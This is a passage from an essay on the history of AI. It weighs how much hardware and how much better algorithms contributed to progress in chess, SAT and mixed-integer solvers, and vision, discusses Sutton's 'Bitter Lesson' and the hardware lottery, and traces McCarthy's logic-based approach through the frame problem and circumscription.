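IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. It used 480 specialised processors to examine 200 million positions a second, according to *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022). Its search method, alpha-beta pruning, was already decades old. Deep Blue's builders had to design a formula for scoring positions, but fast hardware and a known search method were otherwise enough for a problem like chess, where the rules are short and complete and both players can see the whole position.

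Chess programs overtook the human champion despite the combinatorial explosion because hardware improved exponentially. This let programs search steadily deeper, while the human champion stayed at about the same level. Thompson and colleagues compared chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and found that ten times more compute was associated with a gain of 242 points on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. A player who is 242 points ahead can expect to score about 80%.

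This agrees fairly well with the arithmetic above. Grace reports that the builder of Belle, an earlier chess machine, played versions of it against each other and found that each extra level added about 200 points between ratings of 1,400 and 2,000. With ideal pruning, ten times more compute adds 1.3 levels, or about 260 points. Above 2,000, each level added less.

Thompson and colleagues found that Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration also need exponentially more compute for steady gains. The neural scaling law is, if anything, less favorable, since each doubling of compute brings a smaller gain than the last. Logarithmic returns alone are therefore a poor reason to expect logic-based systems to fall behind.

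Hardware's share of the progress in chess is harder to determine. Thompson and colleagues found that differences in compute explained 88% of the variation in strength, and they attribute the other 12% to factors such as better algorithms. But algorithms improved over the same decades as hardware, so a regression can easily overstate compute's contribution. Grace estimates from very noisy data that hardware accounts for about half. According to a study Thompson and colleagues mention, a modern chess program running on a single 100 MHz computer from 1994 would have reached Kasparov's level. Later algorithms would therefore have removed the need for the enormous speed that was sufficient for Deep Blue in 1997.

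### Old solvers on new computers

A cleaner way to separate the effects of hardware and software is to run old programs on new computers and new programs on old computers. Fichte and colleagues did this with computers from 1999 and 2019, giving each solver up to 15 minutes on each of 200 SAT problems. All six main solvers learned clauses from conflicts.

| Solver | Year | Solved on 1999 computer | Solved on 2019 computer |
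|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | 1996 | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff | 2001 | 48 | 71 |
| siege | 2003 | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose | 2016 | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL | 2019 | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat | 2019 | 77 | 195 |

The new solvers averaged 94 problems on the old computer, and the old solvers averaged 80 on the new one. Each group solved 124 problems in total, counting every problem that at least one of its solvers solved. Fichte and colleagues conclude that algorithms have mattered at least as much as hardware.

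The table also suggests that the benefits of better hardware and better algorithms depend on each other. Moving to the 2019 computer let the old solvers solve 27 more problems on average and the new solvers 97 more. Three programs by the computer scientist Donald Knuth, which Fichte and colleagues also tested, are useful here because he wrote them in a uniform style without hardware tricks. His simple backtracking solver solved 6 problems on the old computer and 4 on the new one, while his clause-learning solver went from 31 to 98. Part of the effect may come from developers tuning recent solvers for recent machines, although that wouldn't explain the result for Knuth's programs. Simplifying the formulas before the search let the backtracking solver solve 45 problems on the new computer, so clause learning wasn't the only idea that mattered.

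Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, did something similar for mixed-integer programming. The task is to find the best values for variables under linear constraints when some variables must be whole numbers. It is closely related to SAT. For example, "Ann or Ben must work" becomes a + b ≥ 1, where a and b are each 0 or 1. Solvers search a tree of cases and use linear programming, the easier version without the whole-number requirement, to discard branches that can't contain the best answer.

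Koch and colleagues estimated that computers had become about 20 times faster for this work. On problems that both generations of software could solve, better algorithms gave a further speedup of about 50 times, or about 9 times for linear programming alone. But on one benchmark collection, none of the old solvers could solve 149 of the 240 problems, even after 24 hours on a modern computer. The new solvers typically solved them in about 104 seconds.

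Koch and colleagues found only 14 problems that took the old software between 2 and 24 hours to solve, so twelve times more computing time hardly helped. Most of the newer methods work by shrinking the search tree. For one problem, the old software examined 28,354 cases and took 32 hours on an old computer, while the new software examined one case and took under three seconds on a new computer.

Some estimates of the speed-up from algorithms are far higher than 50. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) reports that mixed-integer solvers doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years with hardware held fixed. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) quotes a speed-up of 780,000 from software between 1991 and 2015, and about 570,000 from hardware over nearly the same period. These estimates are higher partly because Koch and colleagues started from software that already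 contained some of the largest advances. *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023) describes a nearly tenfold gain between two consecutive releases of one solver, when its developers added cutting planes, extra constraints that exclude fractional answers but no whole-number ones.

The scoring method matters at least as much. Koch and colleagues could produce "speed-ups" ranging from 37 to over 8,000 from the same data by changing the time limit and the penalty for unsolved problems. They preferred to report the factor of 50 and the number of newly solvable problems separately.

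Grace controlled for hardware differently, using results from SAT competitions, which run every entry on the same machines. For 189 comparisons between consecutive competitions from 2007 to 2011, the best solving time fell by about 19% a year. The organisers replaced the machines in 2011, so some of the later improvement may come from better hardware. Across her six fields, which also included Go, factoring and machine learning, gains from algorithms were roughly 50–100% as large as gains from hardware. She warns that progress may be unusually fast in fields where it is easy to measure.

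The more recent *GaloisSAT* (Kim, Portner and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner of the 2025 SAT Competition improved on the 2006 winner by a factor of only about two. This is compatible with the large gains that Fichte and colleagues measured, because the factor compares PAR-2 scores, which count an unsolved problem as taking 10,000 seconds, twice the time limit. A solver that fails on 40% of the problems and solves the rest instantly scores 4,000. If a successor fails on only 20%, it scores 2,000, a twofold improvement, even if the newly solved problems would have taken the old solver centuries.

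Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) say in *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* that improving solvers by hand has become harder. They had language models rewrite five solvers from 2024 over 70 rounds, with 800 computing nodes available to test the changes. On the 2025 competition problems, the three best versions each solved between 344 and 347, while the official winner solved 334 on the same machines. The gain is modest and the comparison comes from their own runs, but it shows that more compute can also improve logical search by helping to find better algorithms.

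### Why more chips help less

The factor of 20 that Koch and colleagues measured took about two decades. Training compute for frontier language models now grows that much in under two years, largely because developers can add chips. Logical search is much harder to divide among chips than matrix multiplication.

Unit propagation is one reason. If a thousand rules form a chain in which each rule needs the conclusion of the one before, a thousand processors will take about as many steps as one to apply them. Some simple chains have shortcuts, but the general problem is P-complete, which means that a way to make it dramatically faster with many processors would do the same for every problem a single processor can solve in a reasonable time. Few theorists expect that to be possible. Clause learning adds another sequence of dependent steps, because each learned clause affects which guesses the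 solver makes next.

Memory access is the other difficulty. When a variable gets a value, the solver must visit the clauses that the value might affect, which are scattered through memory, and it does little arithmetic at each one. The standard method reduces these visits by watching only two options in each clause. As long as neither is false, the clause cannot force any variable to take a value, so the solver can ignore it. When one becomes false, the solver looks for another option to watch.

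This saves a lot of work on an ordinary processor, which is good at following one unpredictable sequence of steps. A graphics processor runs its threads in groups of 32 that carry out the same instruction together. If threads in a group need different instructions, they take turns. A graphics processor also hides the delay of fetching data by switching to other work, but there is little other work to switch to within a single propagation.

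Nadel and colleagues describe two attempts to spread one propagation across a graphics processor, with reported speed-ups of up to 15 and 6.7 times. Both speed-ups are relative to simple programs that ran on ordinary processors and didn't use watching. They found no earlier SAT project in which propagation on a graphics processor beat the standard method on an ordinary one.

*TurboSAT* (2025) lists two established approaches to parallel solving on ordinary processors: dividing the search tree among processors, and running several solvers with different strategies at once. If the solver can do no better than exhaustive search, dividing the tree among a thousand processors lets it handle only about ten more variables in the same time.

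Nadel and colleagues got much better results by changing the task. Engineers who test circuits need many random inputs that satisfy a set of constraints, and each one can come from a separate search. Their program runs up to about 100,000 of these searches on one graphics processor and, depending on the test, produced solutions between 83 and 1,571 times faster than a leading program for ordinary processors. It can run so many searches because it abandons any that reach a conflict. This works when the user wants many solutions, but it can never prove that there are none.

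Kim and colleagues kept the usual SAT task and split the work between a graphics processor and ordinary processors. The graphics processor uses gradient descent to find assignments that satisfy as many clauses as possible. The ordinary processors then run clause-learning searches that start from the most promising parts of those assignments. The PAR-2 score was 8.41 times better than the best competing solver's on problems that had a solution, but only 1.29 times better on problems without one. Kim and colleagues sorted the problems into these two kinds beforehand, which a user with a new problem couldn't do.

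This difference matters for logic-based AI because proving a conclusion means showing that its denial has no solution. That requires ruling out every assignment, whereas a lucky guess can settle a problem that has a solution. The smaller gain is therefore probably the better guide to inference.

Linear programming has gained somewhat more from added computing power. In 2020, as far as Koch and colleagues knew, no leading solver used graphics processors, because the matrices in these problems are almost all zeros, which those chips handle poorly. *cuPDLP-C* (2023) and *cuPDLPx* (2025) present solvers that do use them, with a different algorithm that repeatedly multiplies a matrix by a vector. The chips became useful only after researchers found an algorithm that suited them. The tree search for whole-number answers is still harder to divide among processors. Koch and colleagues point out that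 extra processors mainly help by examining more cases at once, while better algorithms are meant to reduce the number of cases.

### What faster search cannot supply

In all these examples, people could write down the whole problem. The rules of chess fit on a page, and a circuit's designers already have an exact description of it. Common-sense knowledge has no such description. The cup rule gives the wrong answer for dogs on leads, and a faster computer would only reach that answer sooner. *The Changing Role of Symbolic Methods in Artificial Intelligence* (Sun, 2026) argues more generally that no amount of reasoning can reconstruct information that the model never represented.

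Better hardware does help a system use knowledge that people have already stated. Adding rules usually gives a program more choices at each step, which makes search harder. If the number of choices rises from 10 to 100, an exhaustive search that could go six steps deep can go only three, and getting back to six takes a million times as much compute. Faster machines and better algorithms therefore keep a larger collection of rules usable. They can also find contradictions in it, using a SAT solver to check whether a set of statements can all be true together.

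But none of this supplies the rules. Cyc, a project to encode common sense by hand, has depended on decades of human labour, and faster inference would not have saved most of it. A contradiction check also wouldn't find the mistake about the dog unless somebody had already stated where the dog was.

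## Does the history of AI show that computation beats built-in knowledge?

Several well-known researchers think that methods using more computation have beaten methods using more human expertise in one field after another, and that this settles whether people should write knowledge into machines by hand. The historical record supports this view fairly well for perception tasks, such as recognising speech and objects. It is weaker evidence against logic-based AI, because the best-documented methods that lost were not logic-based, and some of those that won were search programs.

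### Moravec's million

In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the computers in AI laboratories were about a million times too slow for human-level intelligence. A PDP-10, a typical laboratory computer, took about 160 seconds to perform a simple image operation, such as subtracting the average brightness around each point, on a picture of a million points. Moravec estimated that the human visual system does the equivalent of 10,000 such operations a second, making it 1.6 million times faster than the PDP-10. A separate estimate based on the number of neurons in the nervous system also gave a factor of about a million. Computing was getting cheaper so quickly that he expected a million dollars to buy enough of it for human-level intelligence within ten years.

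He compared AI to early aviation. With a strong enough engine, even a badly shaped aeroplane will fly, and its builders can then improve the shape by experiment. With a weak engine, they have to get the aerodynamics nearly right before it will fly at all. He thought AI researchers had too little computing power, so they spent their time looking for methods that needed little computation and might not exist. He still expected to need "occasional insights into sub-problems", but he thought more computing power would let people test competing ideas instead of arguing about them.

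*Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976) is a sceptical reply from the same month. It is unsigned, but the file carries the initials JMC, presumably John McCarthy's. The commenter doubted that the ideas of the time would be enough even with a billion times the computing power, though he granted that the shortest path to AI might well include Moravec's factor of a million. He also used Moravec's arithmetic against him. If the visual system applies about 1,000 operations to each image and a PDP-10 needs 160 seconds for each operation, the computer should be able to process one picture completely in 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours, and Moravec had already used several times that much computer time.

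This is a strong objection. If slow hardware had been the only obstacle, somebody could have shown a program that understood a single photograph after a weekend of computing, but nobody knew what program to run.

*When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) explains two more decades of history. Computers in general became about 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but AI programs hardly benefited because laboratories bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones. A typical AI computer cost a few million dollars in the 1960s, $100,000 in the early 1980s and $1,000 in 1990, but it still ran at roughly 1 MIPS (a million instructions per second). After 1990, the speed available to individual programs doubled every year and reached about 500 MIPS in 1998. Programs began to read print, transcribe speech and drive vehicles across the country.

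The fact that computing power and AI performance rose together is weak evidence that one caused the other, since researchers also had better ideas in the 1990s than in the 1960s. Chess is a more useful comparison because computer makers lent chess programmers their best machines for the publicity, and chess programs improved steadily through the decades when the rest of AI seemed stuck. But chess also has short, complete rules and a reliable rating scale, so it might have progressed faster than other areas of AI on any hardware.

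Moravec also counted a success for logic as evidence. In 1996 a theorem prover called EQP ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer and proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. At 1 MIPS the same run would have taken nearly five years.

By 1998 he also had something like an answer to the objection about the missing vision program. At 1 MIPS a program has to be extremely efficient, so the best ones were written by hand. At 100 MIPS a program can weigh so many possibilities, and have so many adjustable settings, that a learning procedure chooses the settings better than overworked programmers do. He expected this training to take place on supercomputers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the computer inside a robot. The 1976 estimate had covered only the computing power needed to run a vision program, and finding one by learning takes far more.

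In 1998 he forecast that cheap machines would match the brain's computing power in the 2020s. He now put that power at 100 million MIPS, a hundred times the earlier figure of a million PDP-10s at about 1 MIPS each. Programs did become broadly capable in the 2020s, so the later date looks rather good. But he got the 100 million by estimating that 1,000 MIPS would match the retina and then multiplying by 100,000 because the brain is that much larger. An estimate made this way could easily have been wrong by a factor of a hundred again.

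In a later essay, *ripples and puddles*, he considered the view that hardware is already sufficient and only concepts are missing. He wrote that this can seem plausible for reasoning but is "preposterous for sensing", because eyes and ears deliver megabytes of raw data every second. This focus on sensing limits what his argument can establish about logic-based AI, which is mainly about reasoning.

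### The Bitter Lesson

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, turned this kind of history into a general rule. Rich Sutton, a leading researcher in reinforcement learning, based it on four observations:

1. AI researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their systems.
2. This always helps in the short term, and the researcher finds it satisfying.
3. In the long run progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge can even hold back further progress.
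4. A breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, which uses search and learning to exploit more computation.

The short and long run differ because computation keeps getting cheaper. If its price halves every two years, a dollar buys almost three times as much computation after three years and about a thousand times as much after twenty. A researcher who needs results within three years can do well by adding expertise to the system, but the same choice looks bad twenty years later.

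Few people would dispute that researchers build in what they know, or that this usually helps at first. The claim that it later hinders progress needs more support. Sutton argues that encoding knowledge takes time away from general methods, that people become attached to their approach, and that the added knowledge makes a system complicated and so harder to scale up. These reasons are plausible, but the first two are about how researchers behave. They don't show that a system with some built-in knowledge must do worse than one without it.

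The fourth observation applies equally to search and learning, which readers who take the essay as an argument for neural networks tend to miss. Deep Blue won at chess by search. In Go, researchers spent years using human knowledge of the game to avoid searching, before programs mastered it by combining search with learning from games against themselves. A SAT solver or a theorem prover is also a general method that turns computation into results. The Bitter Lesson therefore counts against Cyc, in which people type in the knowledge, but not against logical inference itself. A logic-based system that learned its own rules would meet Sutton's requirements. The lesson also counts against neural networks that depend on hand-designed features.

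Ideas are still necessary under this rule. Clause learning, which made SAT solvers much better, was an insight about search in general. Sutton opposes only building in knowledge about a particular task, such as a list of good chess openings or the shape of the human vocal tract.

### Speech

The vocal tract example comes from speech recognition, where Sutton's rule fits well. In the 1970s DARPA, the US military's research agency, sponsored a competition between speech recognition systems. Many entrants used what people knew about words, speech sounds and how the vocal tract produces them. Others used hidden Markov models, which were more statistical and did much more computation, and according to Sutton these won.

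A simple hidden Markov model of the word "cat" has three states, one for each sound. Each state has a probability of producing any given slice of a recording and a probability of moving on to the next state. To score the word against a recording, the program multiplies these probabilities along the best path through the states. It does the same for every other word in its vocabulary and picks the word with the highest score. A training procedure sets the probabilities from recorded speech, so nobody has to describe what a "k" sounds like.

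Sphinx II, which Raj Reddy's group at Carnegie Mellon University demonstrated in 1992, learned in this way from hundreds of hours of speech by thousands of volunteers. It had a vocabulary of several thousand words and could follow any English speaker. Moravec reports that it ran on a 15-MIPS workstation with another 100 MIPS of signal-processing circuitry. He describes a similar change in programs for reading print. At around 10 MIPS, the good programs used hand-built detectors for parts of letters. Above 100 MIPS, some programs learned unusual typefaces from examples, and the best later ones learned everything from examples.

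Moravec and Sutton are both advocates, and someone who worked on the losing systems might tell the story differently. Even on Moravec and Sutton's account, the researchers who built those systems seem less foolish than the phrase "bitter lesson" suggests. If learning only overtakes hand-built knowledge at about 100 MIPS, a researcher with a 1-MIPS computer was right to build the knowledge in.

### AlexNet

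Computer vision changed later and more suddenly. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017) reprints the 2012 paper on the network now called AlexNet and adds an account of the events surrounding it. Not long before the 2012 paper, a leading vision conference had rejected a paper by Yann LeCun and his collaborators on the grounds that it used neural networks and so gave no insight into how to design a vision system. Most vision researchers then believed that such systems had to be carefully designed by hand.

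AlexNet had 60 million parameters in eight layers. It learned from 1.2 million photographs, each labeled with one of 1,000 categories. Training took five to six days on two GTX 580 graphics processors with 3 gigabytes of memory each. The usual score was the top-5 error, the share of pictures for which the correct label is not among the system's five best guesses. On a test set from 2010, AlexNet had an error of 17.0%, compared with 25.7% for the best earlier published result. In the 2012 contest, a combination of seven networks had an error of 15.3%, and the runner-up had 26.2%. A single network had an error of about 18%, which would still have won easily.

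The runner-up summarised each picture with hand-designed features, then applied statistical classifiers that had learned from the same sort of labelled examples. This result therefore shows learned features beating hand-designed ones, but it isn't evidence that neural networks beat logic, because none of the systems compared was logic-based.

More computation was only part of what had changed. Other groups, including those of Rajat Raina and Dan Cireşan, had already trained networks on graphics processors, and Cireşan's group had reduced the error on handwritten digits to under 0.3%, close to human performance. Krizhevsky and colleagues say that earlier networks had lacked both computation and labelled data, and they call ImageNet, a collection of labelled images, the essential missing ingredient.

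Their experiments also suggest that two small design changes each helped at least as much as a second graphics processor. Using two graphics processors instead of one let them double the number of filters in most of the layers that scan the picture, which lowered the top-5 error by 1.2 percentage points. A formula that rescales each unit's output according to its neighbours' outputs lowered it by the same amount. On a smaller task, a network that replaced negative numbers with zero reached a given training error six times faster than one with the traditional S-shaped function.

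### Where the human knowledge went

A week after Sutton's essay appeared, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in *A Better Lesson* that human ingenuity had moved into the design of the network, the training procedure and the labels. He thought that people who call this a victory for computation are not counting everything that went into it.

His best example is convolution. A convolutional layer slides the same small grid of weights across the whole picture, so a detector that finds an edge in one corner will find it anywhere else. The designer has built in the knowledge that objects can appear anywhere in the frame. AlexNet's first layer has 96 such grids, each 11 by 11 points in three colours, which makes about 35,000 weights. If every one of the layer's 290,400 units had its own weight for each of the 150,528 numbers that describe the input picture, the layer would need about 44 billion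 weights, and the network would have to learn from examples that objects can appear anywhere.

Sutton names convolution as one of the few notions that modern vision networks keep, but he also advises against building in simple ways of thinking about space or symmetries, and convolution is one of those. His rule therefore seems too strong. A weaker version still holds, because convolution encodes a single fact about all pictures, and nobody had to program a description of a leopard into AlexNet. One of the first readers to comment on Brooks's essay suggested that designers should encode knowledge that rules out wrong solutions without ruling out right ones, and expected the best systems always to combine some of this knowledge with brute force.

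Brooks says that encoding what we want a system to learn in millions of labels is just as much building knowledge in as programming it directly. This is true in the sense that people do the work either way, but it overlooks the main practical difference, which is that labelling lets people pass on knowledge they can't put into words. Almost anyone can label a photograph of a leopard, though hardly anyone can write rules that recognise one. Putting such knowledge into words was the difficulty with Cyc and with the rule about the cup.

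Large language models are an awkward example of Sutton's lesson. Their training uses enormous amounts of computation, but Sutton himself said in 2025 that they also rely on human knowledge, because they learn from text that people wrote. A system that learned only from its own experience, as the best Go programs did, would be a much purer case. This difference may not matter for a comparison with logic-based AI. People wrote the text for other purposes, so the builders got most of that knowledge without paying anyone to state it.

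Brooks also thought that computation would soon stop getting cheaper. Some computer architects were reporting that the doubling time for a single chip was stretching from one year to twenty, and training was already too expensive for most university departments. He was right about the universities, but training compute kept growing, mostly because companies spent more on it. Sutton explained the lesson by the falling price of computation, so the trend has continued for a somewhat different reason than he gave.

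Another weakness is the choice of cases. Chess, Go, speech and vision are fields in which general methods had already won by 2019, so they can't show how often such methods lose. The word "eventually" also makes the rule hard to refute, because wherever hand-built knowledge still leads, a defender can say that there hasn't been enough computation yet. A proper test would list the fields first, set a deadline and then count the fields in which general methods had won by then.

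Predictions published in advance are the closest thing to such a test. In 1976, long before learning became the dominant approach to speech and vision, Moravec blamed a shortage of computing power, though he expected the shortage to last about ten years. In March 2019, before GPT-3 and its successors, Sutton advised betting on general methods that scale, and anyone who followed his advice would have done very well. That is better evidence than the four original cases, even with the reservation about human text.

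### The hardware lottery

Researchers made all these comparisons on the machines they could buy. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) argued that the available hardware partly determines which ideas succeed. An idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

Neural networks are the main example. Researchers had invented backpropagation by the 1960s and had combined it with convolutional networks by 1989, but deep networks became widely accepted only decades later. Hooker largely blames the ordinary processor, which is good at complicated sequences of instructions but poorly suited to matrix multiplication because it has to move data through a single narrow channel to memory. Graphics processors, which companies had developed for video games and films, handle matrix multiplication well.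 In 2012 a team at Google used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, by Hooker's account, another team did the same task with two such cores and four graphics processors.

Symbolic AI was at first luckier than neural networks in the tools available. Until the mid-1990s, the standard languages of AI research were Lisp and Prolog, which handle logical expressions well but are awkward for writing neural networks. No language really suited neural networks until Matlab appeared in 1992. Hooker thinks symbolic AI stayed popular for so long partly because the tools suited it. If so, it benefited from this luck for about thirty years.

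A general shortage of computing power may have delayed neural networks at least as much as the wrong kind of hardware did. On Moravec's figures, a typical AI researcher had about 1 MIPS until 1990, which was far too little to train a large network on any design of chip. The Google project also shows that ordinary processors could do the job, though expensively. If graphics processors gave networks 50 times more useful arithmetic per dollar, and the price of computing halved every two years, ordinary processors would have reached the same point about eleven years later. On these invented but plausible figures, the hardware lottery could explain why networks took over vision in 2012 rather than in the 2020s, but not why they took over at all.

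### Machines built for logic

Engineers did build computers specially for symbolic AI. Lisp machines, which several American companies sold in the 1980s, handled the constant type-checking and memory management of Lisp programs in hardware. Japan's Fifth Generation project was more ambitious. The government started it in 1982 as a ten-year programme and spent more than 50 billion yen on it. It was meant to produce highly parallel computers that ran logic programs directly and used stored knowledge to solve problems, translate and converse. The engineers built working parallel machines, but the project ended without reaching those wider goals.

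If logic had failed mainly for lack of suitable chips, these machines should have helped it more than they did. But they also had a commercial problem that had little to do with logic. Hooker points out that ordinary processors were improving so fast that a specialised design could quickly lose its advantage. If a chip takes three years to develop and ordinary processors double in speed every two, it has to be nearly three times as fast as the processors available at the start just to match those on sale when it launches. By the end of the 1980s, cheaper general-purpose workstations ran Lisp well enough for most customers. Hooker also lists the Connection Machine, another unusual parallel computer of the period, as favouring Lisp and Prolog. Its maker went bankrupt after its initial military research funding ran out.

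Special chips for neural networks failed in the same years. Hooker mentions two from the 1990s that were promising but short-lived, because custom silicon was expensive and there was no consumer market to pay for it. Since both approaches lost their special machines, the loss of Lisp machines and the end of the Fifth Generation project are poor evidence that logic was the worse idea. The later history is better evidence. Neural networks eventually turned out to run well on a cheap mass-market chip. Logic programs already ran well on ordinary processors, which became enormously faster between 1990 and 2010. SAT solvers benefited a great deal from this, but systems of common-sense rules benefited much less because they were limited by a lack of rules.

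### Did logic lose on its merits?

The history of speech recognition is probably the best evidence against a pure hardware explanation. Learned models overtook hand-coded knowledge in speech recognition and in reading print decades before AlexNet, without graphics processors, so a chip suited to matrix arithmetic can't explain their success. As with vision, however, these were contests between two ways of getting knowledge about sounds and shapes into a machine. They provide little evidence about whether learned methods are also better at long chains of reasoning.

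One way to separate merit from luck is to ask whether a failing system lacked time or knowledge. Faster chips might let a logic-based system succeed if it has the knowledge it needs but runs out of time, but they can't supply missing knowledge. By this test, hardware may have held back theorem provers and solvers, but it was not the main problem for projects like Cyc.

Another is to redesign logical methods for the chips that networks use. The results so far are mixed. Linear programming gained once researchers found a suitable algorithm, which suggests that its earlier disadvantage was partly bad luck. Proving that a SAT problem has no solution gained much less, which suggests that this work is harder to divide and would probably remain so on any parallel chip.

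The lottery affects neural networks too. Hooker describes capsule networks, which were supposed to recognise rotated objects and the relation of parts to wholes better than convolutional networks. They ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on graphics processors and Google's specialised chips. Capsule networks may have been a poor idea anyway, but researchers can't find out if they can't train a large version. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same worry about transformers: chips designed for them could make it harder to develop alternatives, such as models that generate text by diffusion.

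*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) argues that researchers and the dominant approach also shape the hardware that companies build. AlexNet was trained on chips paid for by game players, and it was luck that those chips suited neural networks. Companies now design AI chips for neural networks because neural networks already make money. Their hardware advantage is therefore partly a result of their earlier success, and a comparison on current machines will make any neglected method look worse than it might have on hardware designed for it.

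Nobody knows how much worse. Hooker admits that it is hard to model whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. Testing this is also expensive, since a next-generation chip typically costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years to develop. For logical search, the builders would need a good parallel algorithm before they knew what chip to make.

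## Which new ideas has logic-based AI needed, and how did they arrive?

Logic-based AI has mainly needed ideas about how to state knowledge, such as how to write a rule that has exceptions, or how to describe an action without listing everything it leaves unchanged. Most of these ideas came in small steps over several decades, and some failed in ways that took years to notice. McCarthy thought that human-level AI needed more such ideas and that nobody could say when they would come.

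### Five years or five hundred

McCarthy presented his founding article, *Programs with Common Sense*, in 1958. Communications of the ACM's *John McCarthy, 1927* paraphrases the computer scientist Stuart Russell as saying that it was the first to set out in detail how a program might know things and reason with them. Fourteen years later, McCarthy wrote notes to justify further funding from DARPA, which are kept in SAILDART (1972), an archive of files from his laboratory. He thought that researchers had not yet identified all the main problems and that solving them would take at least one "major stroke of genius". He therefore estimated that human-level AI was between five and five hundred years away.

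Thirty-two years later, McCarthy (2004) gave the same range in slides for a lecture at Stanford: "Maybe 5 years. Maybe 500 years." He also said that more of the same would not be enough, whether that meant computers a thousand times faster, more axioms of the same kind in Cyc, or bigger neural networks.

Neural networks have since gone much further than that answer suggests, although more than their size has changed. McCarthy did expect imitations of biology, such as neural networks, to work eventually if they took a more general approach, and he accepted that a learning system might reach human level without anyone understanding how. He called logic the most awkward approach "except for all the others that have been tried".

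John McCarthy joked that AI needed 1.7 Einsteins, two Maxwells, five Faradays and the funding of 0.3 Manhattan Projects, according to BBVA OpenMind's *The True Father of Artificial Intelligence*. The article dates the remark to 1978 but doesn't say where he made it. His obituary in The Bend Bulletin, *McCarthy early theorist of AI coding, e-commerce* (2011), gives the figures as 1.8 Einsteins and a tenth of a Manhattan Project, so he may have told the joke more than once. In both versions, AI needs exceptional scientists more than money, and no budget can guarantee finding them.

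When he was being serious, McCarthy thought AI would probably not come from a single Einstein. *Machinery of the Mind* (Johnson, 1984) reports him saying that a brilliant idea might come any day, but that AI was more probably a slow science like genetics, in which about a century passed between Mendel's peas and the double helix. McCarthy's short undated talk *AI will be simple* gives logic as an example of this slow progress. Leibniz invented binary numbers but not propositional logic, which George Boole invented 150 years later. Boole in turn did not invent predicate logic, which has variables and is the kind of logic the cup rule uses.

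This account is vulnerable because it relies on someone's judgment of which ideas are missing. In 2007 McCarthy blamed the "scandalous weakness" of Go programs on their inability to divide a position into parts, analyse each one and work out how they interact. Nobody programmed this ability into the systems that later mastered Go by search and learning. McCarthy correctly expected that faster search alone would not be enough for Go, but he misjudged what else it needed.

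### What an action leaves alone

The best-documented missing idea in logic-based AI concerns the seemingly trivial question of whether Mary's full cup of tea is still full after she switches on the light.

McCarthy's formalism for such stories, the situation calculus, treats a situation as a snapshot of the world. If s is a situation and a is an action, Result(a, s) is the situation that follows. A rule can then state what flipping the switch does to the light. But the program can't conclude anything about the tea, because no rule mentions what light switches do to tea. Somebody has to add one:

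Full(cup, s) → Full(cup, Result(flip, s))

If the cup is full in situation s, it is still full after someone flips the switch. Researchers call a sentence like this a frame axiom. McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named the frame problem in 1969, in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*.

The number of frame axioms grows quickly. Here is a world with four actions and five properties:

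| Action | Mary's place | Cup's place | Cup held | Cup full | Light on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | Changes | Changes if held | Same | Same | Same |
| Pick up cup | Same | Same | Changes | Same | Same |
| Put down cup | Same | Same | Changes | Same | Same |
| Flip switch | Same | Same | Same | Same | Changes |

Each "Same" needs a frame axiom, so this world needs 15 of them and only five rules about what changes. (It also needs one more for the case in which Mary walks without the cup.) In general, with A actions, F properties and E pairs in which the action affects the property, the count is:

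frame axioms = A × F − E

A domain with 100 actions, 500 properties and three effects per action needs 49,700 frame axioms, although it has only 300 effects. The number of frame axioms doubles if separate axioms state that true facts stay true and false facts stay false. The program also has to apply these axioms, and for a ten-step plan it makes about 5,000 inferences to establish that nearly all the properties stay the same at each step.

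Faster computers help with the inferences, and a short program could print all 49,700 axioms from the table. The real difficulty is that printing the axioms is safe only if the table lists every effect of every action. A logical theory needs a way to state that assumption and to revise it when a new fact turns up.

In 1971 Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson described a way around this problem in STRIPS, a planning program that gives each action a list of facts to add and a list of facts to delete. All other facts carry over to the next situation. This works well in simple worlds, and planning programs still use versions of it. But the assumption that nothing else changes is part of the program's code, so the system can't reason about whether it holds.

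In *From Here to Human-Level AI*, McCarthy describes two related problems. The qualification problem is that nobody can state all the preconditions of an action. For example, travelling by air requires wearing clothes, but travel agents don't mention it. The ramification problem concerns the side effects of actions. If Mary walks to the kitchen holding a cup, the cup moves there too.

### Rules with exceptions

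In ordinary logic, new facts never invalidate a conclusion. If a program has derived that the cup is in the kitchen, no additional fact can make it withdraw this. Logicians call such reasoning monotonic. Everyday reasoning is not monotonic. Most people will assume that Tweety flies if they are told it is a bird, and drop the assumption when they hear it is a penguin.

In 1980 a single issue of the journal *Artificial Intelligence* contained three ways to formalise this. McCarthy proposed circumscription, Raymond Reiter proposed default logic, and Drew McDermott and Jon Doyle proposed a system they called non-monotonic logic.

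Circumscription can repair the rule that failed for dogs on leads. Under the new version, if p holds x, p is in l, and x is not abnormal, then x is in l. A second rule is that dogs on leads are abnormal. The program then assumes that as few things as possible are abnormal. If it is told only that Mary is in the kitchen holding a cup, it can treat the cup as normal and conclude that the cup is in the kitchen. If it is told that she is holding a dog's lead, the dog counts as abnormal, and the program no longer concludes that the dog is in the kitchen. Programmers can add new kinds of exception without editing the first rule.

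The formula in McCarthy's slides is:

E(P, Z) ∧ ∀P′ ∀Z′ [E(P′, Z′) → ¬(P′ < P)]

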